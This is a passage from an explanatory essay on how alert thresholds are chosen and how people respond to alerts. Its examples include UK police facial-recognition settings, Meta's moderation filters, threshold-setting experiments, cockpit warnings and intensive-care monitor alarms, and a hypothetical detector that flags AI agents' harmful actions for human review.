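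Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council's documents recorded the complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

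A chief constable made the choice on behalf of the council and for all forces. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, justifies it as a balance between fairness and the need to find true matches. The Home Office, which bought the software, issues no guidance on thresholds. This was a deliberate choice between values, unlike a default that everyone forgot to change. The share of searches that returned somebody fell from 56% to 14%, but this is weak evidence for the choice because it doesn't show how many searches returned the right person. The lost matches could have been real suspects, innocent people, or both.

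Even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the correct matches in the laboratory's tests, but the pictures were mostly sharp and well lit. A blurred frame from a security camera may give a much lower score for the right person, and according to the report, thresholds may need adjusting for image quality. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that most of the lost matches were false. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches that Police Scotland made on the same database, or 1.5%. This suggests that few of the faces the software lists turn out to be useful, although Scottish and English forces may count leads differently. To judge the trade-off properly, the chiefs needed to know how many of the lost matches had led to the right person, and Wilding and Boffey don't report this.

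False matches affect people whose old custody photographs are in the database, not the person in the new picture. The laboratory found that most of the people falsely matched belong to the same group as the person being sought. If the threshold is too high, some attackers go unidentified, which harms their victims and anyone they attack next.

Those who defend the lower threshold argue that a false match does little damage, because a trained operator and then an investigator must check it and look for other evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. In a small number of cases, officers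 relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The cost C in the formula therefore depends on how carefully people act after the alert, and the chief constable who sets the threshold can't assume that they all follow the guidance.

Police forces objected to the threshold and got it changed within weeks, but the people in the photographs could not object because they did not know about the bias or the decision. Jones (2026) told Parliament, in an earlier answer also headed *Police*, that Home Office officials had seen early findings in March 2024 and ministers heard that October. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out more than a year later. About a week after that, its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing on behalf of the elected commissioners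 who oversee local forces, said in the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that if nobody had come to harm, this was more by luck than design.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold they now use, but published figures narrow the possible range. The Home Office's summary puts correct matches at over 99% at the setting police use, and in the laboratory's tests the software reached 99% only at a threshold of 0.80 or below. In the year to March 2026, 74% of 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. If forces counted as they did in 2024, that is well above even the 56% of searches that did so before the threshold was raised.

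This kind of policing does not require secrecy. In its national guidance on live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in the street, the College of Policing says false alerts should usually affect no more than one person in 1,000. Scores from different software are not comparable, but the public can check the police against a target like this.

The police could also have changed the software instead of moving the threshold. Their version dates from 2020, and its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which the laboratory found could run without statistically significant bias at some settings. In November 2026 it also announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology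 (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Meta's filters

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses detectors that estimate how likely a post or comment is to break its rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid a comment as hostile only when its system was 80% certain. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, managers lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

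Pauker and Kassirer's formula converts these percentages into ratios of how bad the two errors are. At 80%, hiding a harmless comment counts as four times as bad as leaving up a hostile one. At 25%, it counts as a third as bad, so the relative weight of the two errors changed by a factor of 12.

Meta may also have lowered the threshold because hostile comments had become much more common. If it had calibrated the scores in calmer times, a comment scored at 25% would then have had more than a 25% chance of being hostile. For a score of 25% in October to mean the same as 80% before the war, the odds that a comment was hostile would have had to rise twelvefold. If they rose less, at least part of the drop in the threshold reflected a change of values.

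Meta explained its choice of thresholds in terms of values. In December 2023, the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews the company's moderation decisions, wrote that Meta had lowered several thresholds to put safety first, accepting that it would remove more posts that broke no rule. The board was ruling on an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. A filter had removed the video, and another automated decision rejected the user's appeal. No person looked at it until the board took up the case, after which Meta restored it with a warning screen. The false alarm hurt the user and everyone who might have learned from the video. By 11 December, Meta had still not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels.

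In January 2025, Meta instead raised the threshold for removing content across its platforms. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would require much higher confidence from its filters before taking content down. For less serious violations, it would act only after someone reported a post. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 80 to 90%. The error rate was probably higher among posts that scored just above the old threshold, which are the posts that a higher threshold leaves up. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called the change a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

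More of the burden now fell on the targets of abuse, who had to see it and report it before Meta would act. They could object to a particular post but not to the threshold, and Meta did not publish the new confidence levels. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. The following month, Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half from one quarter to the next. Over the same period, bullying and harassment became slightly more common on Facebook, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

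## Do people set thresholds well?

People disagree about how bad each error is, so it is hard to say how close the police chiefs or Meta's managers came to the best threshold. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the penalty for each error and compare people's thresholds with the one the formula gives. The few researchers who have done this found that people mostly move a threshold in the right direction when circumstances change, but not far enough.

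### A fault detector with a dial

Botzer and colleagues asked 72 industrial engineering students to run a simulated quality control station. A detector measured the density of the raw material and showed red for a likely fault or green for an intact product. The student then decided whether to make the product or scrap it, knowing only which colour the detector showed. Students set the detector's threshold by moving a line along a bar, and could move it again after every ten products. After each product they saw whether they had been right and how many points they had lost. The points were worth up to about $7 in total.

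Each student worked through four batches of 40 products. In each batch, either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty. Students lost either 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse. They knew all these numbers, so they could work out the costs and the base rate in the formula for β*. Botzer and colleagues recorded each threshold as the natural logarithm of β, the likelihood ratio at which the detector turned red. On this scale, 0 is the point where the two bell curves cross, and higher values mean stricter thresholds.

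When the costs of the two errors were swapped, the best threshold moved by about 1.7 units, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. The relative cost of the errors had changed almost sixfold, and they behaved as if it had changed by a factor of about 1.6. When the share of faulty products changed from 15% to 85%, the best threshold moved by 3.5 units and theirs by 1.9. Psychologists use the term "sluggish beta" for this tendency to set thresholds too low when the best one is high and too high when it is low. Earlier experimenters had mostly seen it in people who judged cases themselves, and had to infer the threshold from their answers. The students showed the same tendency even though they set the threshold themselves on a dial they could see.

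How far the students moved the threshold depended on what else they could see. One third saw only the costs and the share of faulty products. Another third also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for any threshold they were considering. The rest saw predictive values, meaning the chance that a red product was faulty and the chance that a green one was intact. Students who saw predictive values adapted almost perfectly to the share of faulty products, moving the threshold by about 3.6 units, but moved it by only about 0.2 units when the costs changed. Those who saw hit and false-alarm rates responded more to costs (about 0.8 units) and much less to the share of faulty products (about 1.2 units).

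A second experiment, with 57 students, compared the two kinds of change directly. Each student worked through three batches in a random order. In the basic batch, 30% of products were faulty and a false alarm cost 2.4 times as much as a miss, which made 1.72 the best threshold. One of the other batches had the same costs but 85% faulty products. The other had 30% faulty products, but a miss cost more than five times as much as a false alarm. Botzer and colleagues chose these numbers so that the best threshold for both of these batches was −0.86. The table shows how much lower the students set their thresholds in these two batches than in the basic one.

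| | More products are faulty | Misses cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Best difference | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Students who saw predictive values | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Afterwards, students often said they had looked for a threshold that made them about 95% sure of one thing and about 85% sure of another, for example that a green product was intact and a red one faulty. The average settings fit this rule of thumb well. The rule takes little account of costs, because 95% sounds good whatever an error costs. As a result, the students who saw predictive values chose thresholds much like those of someone who only wants to maximise the number of correct decisions, though they may not have meant to ignore the costs. The students had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a customary standard, so other people might aim for a different figure.

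The rule did limited damage when faults were this common, but it could make a detector nearly useless for rare problems. In the earlier example, a company's AI agents perform 100 harmful actions among 100,000 a day, and its detector has a d′ of 2. Someone who wanted 80% of alerts to be real would need a threshold of about 4.9, and the detector would then catch one harmful action every five or six days. Botzer and colleagues note that their rule predicts such extreme thresholds for very rare faults, but they did not test whether people would choose them. They recommend calculating thresholds and setting them automatically wherever possible.

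### Wrong moves that cost little

An earlier experiment seems more encouraging. As Botzer and colleagues report, Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen found in 1998 that people who adjusted a warning system's threshold themselves did almost as well as people whose system used the best threshold automatically. But they adjusted it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Both results can be true because harm changes very little near the best threshold. In the example of the AI agents, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold is 1 and the total harm equals about 31,700 false alarms. At 1.1 it is about 32,000, and at 1.2 about 32,700. Moving the threshold from 1.1 to 1.2 is therefore a mistake, but it raises the harm by only 2%, because the drop in false alarms nearly makes up for the extra misses. At a threshold of 2, the harm is 65% greater than at the best setting. A person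 can therefore make many wrong moves and still do well, as long as the threshold stays close to the best one.

This probably at least partly explains Lehto's result, although the share of wrong moves doesn't measure their size. People may also make up for a badly set warning by looking at the evidence themselves, which Botzer's students could not do.

The same flatness makes the average settings in Botzer's first experiment look quite good. The paper's hit rates imply a detector with a d′ of about 2.45. With that detector, the best thresholds would have lost about 5.1 points per product, and the average settings of the students who saw predictive values would have lost about 5.7. Those students actually lost 8.7, and the students who saw neither kind of extra information lost 11.8. Students went against the detector's signal in 5 to 10% of cases, and individual settings varied widely around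 the average. That variation matters if a hospital asks one person to set its threshold, because that person's setting may be far from the average of two dozen.

### Which setting helps me?

The formula for β* assumes that the detector makes the decision alone. When a person decides after seeing the alert, the best threshold also depends on the person. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) illustrates this with collision alarms in cars. Novice drivers miss many dangers, so a sensitive alarm might suit them best. But novices may also brake suddenly at a false alarm that experts would ignore, so a less sensitive alarm might be safer. Only a test with actual drivers can show which effect matters more.

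Gadala and colleagues ran such a test with a simulated spell-checker. Forty-seven people, most of them students, each edited four passages of about 650 words, two with a sensitive setting and two with a stricter one. On an easy passage, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 misspelled words and 9 correct ones. The stricter setting highlighted 7 misspelled words and 3 correct ones. Both settings therefore produced nine errors, but only the stricter one missed misspelled words.

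The better editors left 30% fewer errors in the easy passages when they used the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On difficult passages, the setting made almost no difference to the better editors. Only one of eight statistical tests found that the best setting depends on ability alone, which is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that it depends on ability and difficulty together.

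Participants then said which version they preferred. Among the 35 who had a preference, it did not reliably match the version that had helped them more. Good spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the choice made a large difference. However, nobody had told participants how many errors they had left, and they stated a preference afterwards instead of setting a threshold. The group was also small. About 24 of the 35 would have had to choose the better version for the result to be statistically significant, so people may have a modest ability to choose well that this test missed.

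In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) found a more favourable result in a simulated computer security task. People who could choose the threshold trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and performed better than people who had to use a fixed low threshold. But those with a choice tended to prefer high thresholds, which produce fewer false alarms, so they may have done better because of the higher threshold rather than the choice. Testing this would require a third group with the same high thresholds and no choice. Wiczorek and Zirk also found that people who were more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds. If the same holds at work, the protection a detector gives could depend on who sets its threshold.

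### What users can and cannot see

*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) analyzes when users could set thresholds correctly, and it offers a common explanation for these results. Users respond strongly to false alarms, which makes it hard for them to work out the correct threshold, and they have difficulty collecting the information they need.

A false alarm interrupts whoever receives it, and that person usually finds out soon that nothing was wrong. The user may learn of a miss much later or never, unless somebody samples the cases that raised no alert. Someone who adjusts a threshold in response to what they notice will therefore tend to raise it, even if the misses do more harm. The bias can instead favor a lower threshold if people notice the misses more, as when British police forces complained about the leads they lost at a stricter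 face-matching threshold.

Even a user who reacted calmly to false alarms would need a lot of experience to choose a good threshold. Suppose one setting catches 84% of problems and another catches 50%. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 30 real problems at each setting to tell them apart reliably. A user who meets one real problem a month would need five years, and would have to find out about every miss. In that time, the base rate or the detector would probably change.

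The user's own skill can also distort the evidence, as *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) showed with an experiment on controlling an industrial process. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of the hours when a fault is developing and in 10% of normal hours. A careless operator lets faults develop in 10% of hours, so half of the alarms are real. A careful operator lets them develop in only 2% of hours, so only about 16% of the alarms are real, even though the threshold is the same.

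The alarm looks bad to the careful operator, and the threshold looks too low. The formula for β* also gives a higher threshold when faults become rarer. Raising the threshold makes sense if the operator prevents faults without the alarm's help. But if faults are rare because the operator responds to alarms early, a higher threshold will bring some of them back. The predictive value is the same in both situations, so the operator can't use it to distinguish them. It is also a poor way to compare two hospital wards or two factories, since the worse-run one may appear to have the better alarm.

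### Having a dial and feeling in control

Some research suggests that people who set a threshold badly may not know that they had little control over the outcome. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked while others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it came with a setting, whether or not the setting worked. When the feed was not what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting's effects were random.

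A larger follow-up, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had different controls or none. In the earlier study, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Here the estimated effect was about 0.13 points, and no effect was still plausible. Fewer than a third of the people with a fake slider touched it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%.

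One possible reason for the difference is that moving the fake slider in the earlier study brought up new posts, which was useful because participants saw only ten at a time. In the follow-up, participants could scroll down to see more.

Psychologists have claimed since the 1970s that merely choosing something, such as a lottery ticket, makes people think they are more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested this idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choice rarely made people expect better outcomes unless it really did make those outcomes more likely. It would therefore be wrong to assume that anyone who sets an alert threshold will overestimate what it does.

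Giving people a little control has a clearer effect on whether they accept a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well school students had done in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

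In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% of those who could not adjust the model chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% of those who could adjust it by 5, and 68% of those who could adjust it by 2. People wanted some control but hardly seemed to care how much, even though an adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct only a small part of a typical error of 17.5.

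In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. For the next round of predictions, 30% of them chose to use the model unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had never been able to adjust it. Limited control helped accuracy here. People who chose to adjust the model by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model alone, while those who chose to rely on themselves were off by 24.5.

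But the model in these experiments predicted better than the people using it. If slight control makes a bad system equally acceptable, an organisation could win its staff's consent by giving them a control that has almost no effect. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, and their participants adjusted individual predictions, not thresholds. Gadala and colleagues, citing Meyer and Sheridan, also note that adjustable thresholds let organisations pass responsibility for some failures to users. The people who blamed themselves for a random slider might well accept that responsibility.

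### From students to committees

Most of the people in the threshold experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks for small rewards. Professionals know their field and have more at stake, so they may take more care. But the students' task was easier in other ways. Botzer and colleagues told them the exact costs and the share of faulty products, gave them unlimited time to choose a threshold, and showed them the result of every decision. A nurse who adjusts a heart-rate limit knows something about the patient but otherwise has none of these advantages.

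Professional skill may not help people much in setting thresholds. Good spellers were no better at recognising the spell-checker setting that suited them. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Following advice is not the same as setting a threshold, but the finding is a reason to doubt that experience protects people from misusing a detector. Dietvorst and colleagues call for research with professional forecasters.

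A more important difference between committees and students is that committees can calculate the threshold. A hospital committee with good test data can agree that a miss is as bad as, say, 50 false alarms, and have an analyst work out the best threshold. Nobody then has to judge by feel how far to move it, which is where the students went wrong. The committee still has to agree on how many false alarms equal a miss, and none of these experiments tested how well groups do that.

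The information the committee sees while deciding may matter too. Some hospitals already show clinicians the predictive values for each threshold, and Botzer's results suggest that these will help the committee adapt to how common a condition is. But they may also lead it to choose a threshold where most alerts are real, even when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. In the second experiment, students moved the threshold less than half as far as the change in costs required, whether they saw predictive values or hit and false-alarm rates. Adding a column with the total harm at each threshold, counting each miss as an agreed number of false alarms, would show the committee the consequences of both kinds of error.

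A committee is also further from the alerts than the people who respond to them. Its members may be less irritated by false alarms, but they depend on others to report them, and those who complain most may not be those who suffer most. People who adjust their own settings, such as nurses or the programmers who write permission rules for the coding agent Claude Code, are more like the participants in these experiments, in that they feel every interruption and seldom have an analyst to do the calculation for them.

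## What do frequent alerts do to the people who answer them?

In 2010, American newspapers reported the death of a hospital patient whose monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that it had contributed to the death. The monitor's threshold had worked, since the slowing heart set off the alarms. But an alert protects a patient only if somebody acts on it, and how people respond depends partly on the alerts they have answered before.

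*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Rice and Corvin, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the term "alarm fatigue" only when exposure to too many alarms has caused a weaker response. That cause is difficult to establish. A nurse may also answer late because another patient needs her, or because she has correctly learned that this particular alarm is nearly always false.

### A second detector behind the first

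A person who answers alerts is also a detector. A nurse who hears a beep looks at the patient and the screen, judges how serious the situation is, and acts if it seems serious enough. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe people who check an AI system's output in the same terms that engineers use for machines. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive. These terms also apply to a radiologist reading a flagged mammogram or a programmer approving an AI agent's commands.

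A nurse may let a real alarm pass because she can't tell from the tracing that it is real, and a better display or more training might help her. Or she may see signs of trouble but want stronger ones before interrupting other work, and lessons in reading heart tracings won't change that. Langer and colleagues add that when the error is unfairness rather than inaccuracy, people also have to choose a standard of fairness. Otherwise two responders can look at the same output and disagree about whether it contains an error.

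An alert should reduce how much further evidence the responder requires. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the detector both have a d′ of 1, problems are as common as harmless cases, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where 0 lies halfway between the bell curves for harmless cases and problems, the person's best threshold without a detector is −0.69. It falls to −1.32 after an alert, because the alert is already evidence of a problem, and rises to 0.31 when the detector gives no alert.

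These values hold only while the detector's threshold is −0.3. If an engineer lowered it to −1, the same formula would give the responder a best threshold of −0.99 after an alert and 0.84 after silence. Each alert would be weaker evidence, and the responder would have to notice this and adjust, perhaps without knowing that the setting had changed.

People tend to adjust too little to imperfect signals. In an early experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, listeners tried to detect a sound while an imperfect visual signal showed when one was likely. They took the signal into account, but less than they should have. But when the signal was very accurate, they seemed to listen less carefully and follow it, although the sound alone was still the better guide.

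The best setting for the detector, in turn, depends on the person who answers its alerts. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the machine and its operator as two linked detectors, as in a cockpit or the control room of a power plant. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the machine on its own the best balance of hits and false alarms. They found that this threshold is not the best one for the machine and operator together, and concluded that designers could improve performance a great deal by considering the operator's workload when they choose the threshold.

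In the earlier example, a company's AI agents take 100 harmful actions a day. At a threshold of 2, its detector catches 50 of them and raises 2,270 false alarms. At a threshold of 1, it catches 84 and raises 15,850 false alarms. The lower threshold was the best setting for the detector alone if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If staff must confirm each alert before anything happens, and they recognise 90% of the real ones when they have time to read carefully, they stop 45 harmful actions at a threshold of 2. At a threshold of 1, they have almost seven times as many alerts to read. If haste reduces the share of real alerts they recognise to below about 54%, they will stop fewer than 45 harmful actions, and the more sensitive setting will make the company less safe.

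Sorkin and Woods also considered cases where the operator and the machine receive partly the same noise, which makes the operator a weaker check. This happens at the bedside. The UCSF monitors normally displayed only two of their seven leads. Researchers there examined 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm in which the heart quivers instead of beating. In 8 of them, interference had spoiled every lead but one, and the clean lead was often not on the screen. When it wasn't, a nurse who checked the monitor would have seen the same false emergency as the software. Looking at the patient would have given her independent information, such as that he was brushing his teeth.

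### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

A detector gives people information even when it is silent. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a fire alarm. People show compliance when they leave the building because the alarm sounds, and reliance when they stay at their desks because it hasn't. Joachim Meyer introduced these terms, which are useful here because moving a threshold strengthens the grounds for one and weakens the grounds for the other. The table gives the figures for the company's detector, where 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful.

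| Threshold | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | Chance that an unflagged action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 1,200 |

At a threshold of 3, staff have good reason to study every alert, but an unflagged action is almost as likely to be harmful as one that nobody has scored. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes the absence of an alert reassuring, but each alert is then much weaker evidence of harm. A responder who takes alerts less seriously after the change is therefore partly right.

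In practice, false alarms and misses each weaken both compliance and reliance. Ruskin and colleagues cite three studies in which frequent false alarms sharply reduced compliance and somewhat reduced reliance. Frequent misses mainly reduced reliance, but they also made people less willing to act on the alerts they did get.

Distrust can spread to other detectors. In experiments that Ruskin and colleagues describe, people who worked with several warning devices trusted all of them less when one was unreliable, even if the experimenters had told them that the devices were unconnected. The effect was weaker with eight devices but still present. People had no good reason to trust the other devices less, because those worked as well as before. This could matter on a hospital ward, where a heart-rate alarm at UCSF made the same two beeps as alarms for blood pressure and breathing. It could also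 matter in a cockpit, since the Boeing 707 had about 188 possible alerts and the later 747 had about 455.

People may also count a correct alert as false. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast has worked properly, but people who think of it as a fire alarm will trust it less. Those who set thresholds won't anticipate this loss of trust if they look only at whether the score was accurate.

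### Does crying wolf make people ignore alerts?

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, ran a laboratory study of how a warning's predictive value affects how quickly people respond. Later researchers cite the study for the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people comply less with alerts as false alarms become more common. If nine warnings in ten are false, for example, an operator in the middle of something important may be right to finish it before responding.

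An experiment on pilots suggests that too few alerts can be worse than too many. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying. A small display showed nearby aircraft, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. About half were going to pass within three miles, which counted as a conflict. For one group of 12 pilots, an alert meant to warn of conflicts made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in every 80 aircraft. For another 12, a lower alert threshold gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

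The pilots with the more sensitive alert did much better. Their d′ for telling conflicts from harmless traffic was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the other group, and their error on the flying task was 11% smaller. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better flying to reliance on the alert, which missed so little that pilots could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent. These pilots also showed a mild cry-wolf effect, taking about a second longer to respond in some conditions. The delay may even have helped by giving them more time to see where the other aircraft was going.

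The result is a weak basis for lowering thresholds elsewhere. Both groups were small. The two alerts had almost the same d′ (1.33 and 1.54), so Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the pilots improved so much. They call the first alert "miss-prone", but it produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. They compared a balanced alert with a sensitive one, and did not test an alert whose errors were mostly misses. Conflicts were also very common, so about 70% of the sensitive group's alerts were real. If 1 aircraft in 100 were on a conflicting course, about 2% of the same alert's warnings would be real. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger for rare events.

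Colcombe also ran four experiments for a dissertation on alerts in the same kind of traffic display, and higher false-alarm rates made people worse at the other task they were doing. The two results conflict, but both are possible because a lower threshold lets people stop watching between alerts and also interrupts them more often. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much watching they would otherwise do and how long each interruption takes.

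Designers have tried to reduce this trade-off by giving alerts several levels. In theory this should help, because a plain beep doesn't show whether the score was just above the threshold or far above it. If a person with a d′ of 2 could see the score of a detector with a d′ of 2 and use it perfectly, their combined d′ would be √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, instead of the 2.6 possible with a plain alert. Wickens and Colcombe tested alerts with a middle level for uncertain cases and found no general benefit. Pilots flew slightly worse with them in the first experiment, and were less accurate with them in the second when the flying was difficult. They had to interpret the extra information while their hands and eyes were busy.

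The way an alert reached the pilots mattered more. With the balanced alert, the same pilots had a d′ of 2.14 when a voice announced it and 1.37 when the edge of the display changed colour. Someone who sets the threshold but lets others choose how alerts sound and look may be handing over an equally important decision.

Air traffic controllers seem to withstand false alarms well. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five control facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close together, and 47% were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, or more aircraft coming too close together. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the data come from professionals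 doing their normal work, unlike the data from most laboratory studies.

Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, which may explain the result. They watch the traffic continuously, so the alert backs up their own judgement, whereas a nurse with a patient in another room depends on the alarm to know that anything has happened. Ruskin and colleagues also credit the controllers' professionalism and constant involvement in the task, and suggest that false alerts may sometimes make controllers more aware of the situation. But they note that air traffic staff, too, have switched off alerts they found unreliable.

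Other counts of needless alerts in air traffic control are higher but less informative about the cry-wolf effect. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were a nuisance. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded. If the lack of a response helps to classify an alert as needless, the estimate can't be used to check whether controllers ignored alerts they should have answered. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. The two real alerts were too few to measure how well controllers responded to real ones.

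The action an alert calls for may matter as much as its accuracy. Ruskin and colleagues describe a simulation in which people watched aircraft approach an airport. Some received an alert 15 seconds before a possible collision and only had to keep an eye on the situation. Others received one 5 seconds before and had to report the danger at once. The experimenters varied the reliability of the alerts from 100% down to 70%, which changed response times to the early alert but hardly affected those to the late one. If this holds elsewhere, alerts at the lowest escalation levels, which require only attention, will lose their effect first.

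### A month of alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitor alarms are wrong far more often than the alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments were. During the 31 days of recordings at UCSF, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from those two beds about every four minutes. If each took a minute to check, she would spend a quarter of her shift checking them.

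Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using all seven leads and, when needed, blood pressure and medical records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. One patient, whose heartbeat left only a faint trace in most leads, set off 45% of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, so were about 80% of the alarms from other patients.

Many true alarms needed no response. A third of all the alarms, audible and silent, were for premature beats from the heart's lower chambers. Hospitals treated these beats with drugs until a trial published in 1989 linked the treatment to more deaths than a placebo. Monitors still report the beats, although UCSF had set these alarms to silent.

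Ignoring the rest would still be dangerous. The monitors raised about 3,500 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, excluding 334 episodes in one patient whose implanted device ended each of them. Only 168 of these alarms were real. Twelve lasted 30 seconds or longer, and all twelve were life-threatening emergencies, so about 1 alarm in 300 was an emergency of this kind. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a nurse should respond if missing an emergency is more than about 300 times as bad as a needless check, and it surely is. But the formula treats each check in isolation, and a nurse who gives every alarm her full attention has less time for everything else her patients need.

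The UCSF team measured the number of alarms and their accuracy but did not time the nurses' responses, so its figures can't show that false alarms slowed anyone down.

Fidler and colleagues used the same recordings to study how nurses adjusted heart-rate limits. When a nurse changed a patient's limits, the first change typically came 17.9 hours after the patient's first heart-rate alarm, by which time there had been eight alarms. The changes were small, with a median increase of 5 beats per minute in the upper limit and a median decrease of 1 in the lower limit. In one case, a nurse lowered the lower limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms in five minutes. The patient's heart rate kept dropping slightly below 48, and 41 more alarms followed in the next 2.6 hours. Overall, alarms were no less frequent after the first adjustment than before it.

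The students in Botzer's experiments also moved their thresholds too little, but nurses have a better reason to be cautious. As Fidler and colleagues point out, a further drop of 5 beats per minute may be crucial when a patient's lower heart-rate limit is already 45. Nurses have more room to raise an upper limit safely, and leaving it unchanged can cause very frequent alarms. One UCSF patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the patient's monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

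### What happens when a hospital cuts its alarms

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a 20-bed unit for heart and transplant patients that changed 17 settings on its monitors and retrained its 39 nurses. The number of alarms in a ten-week period fell 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319. The unit had more patients in the second period, so the drop per patient was larger, from 88 alarms a day to 59.

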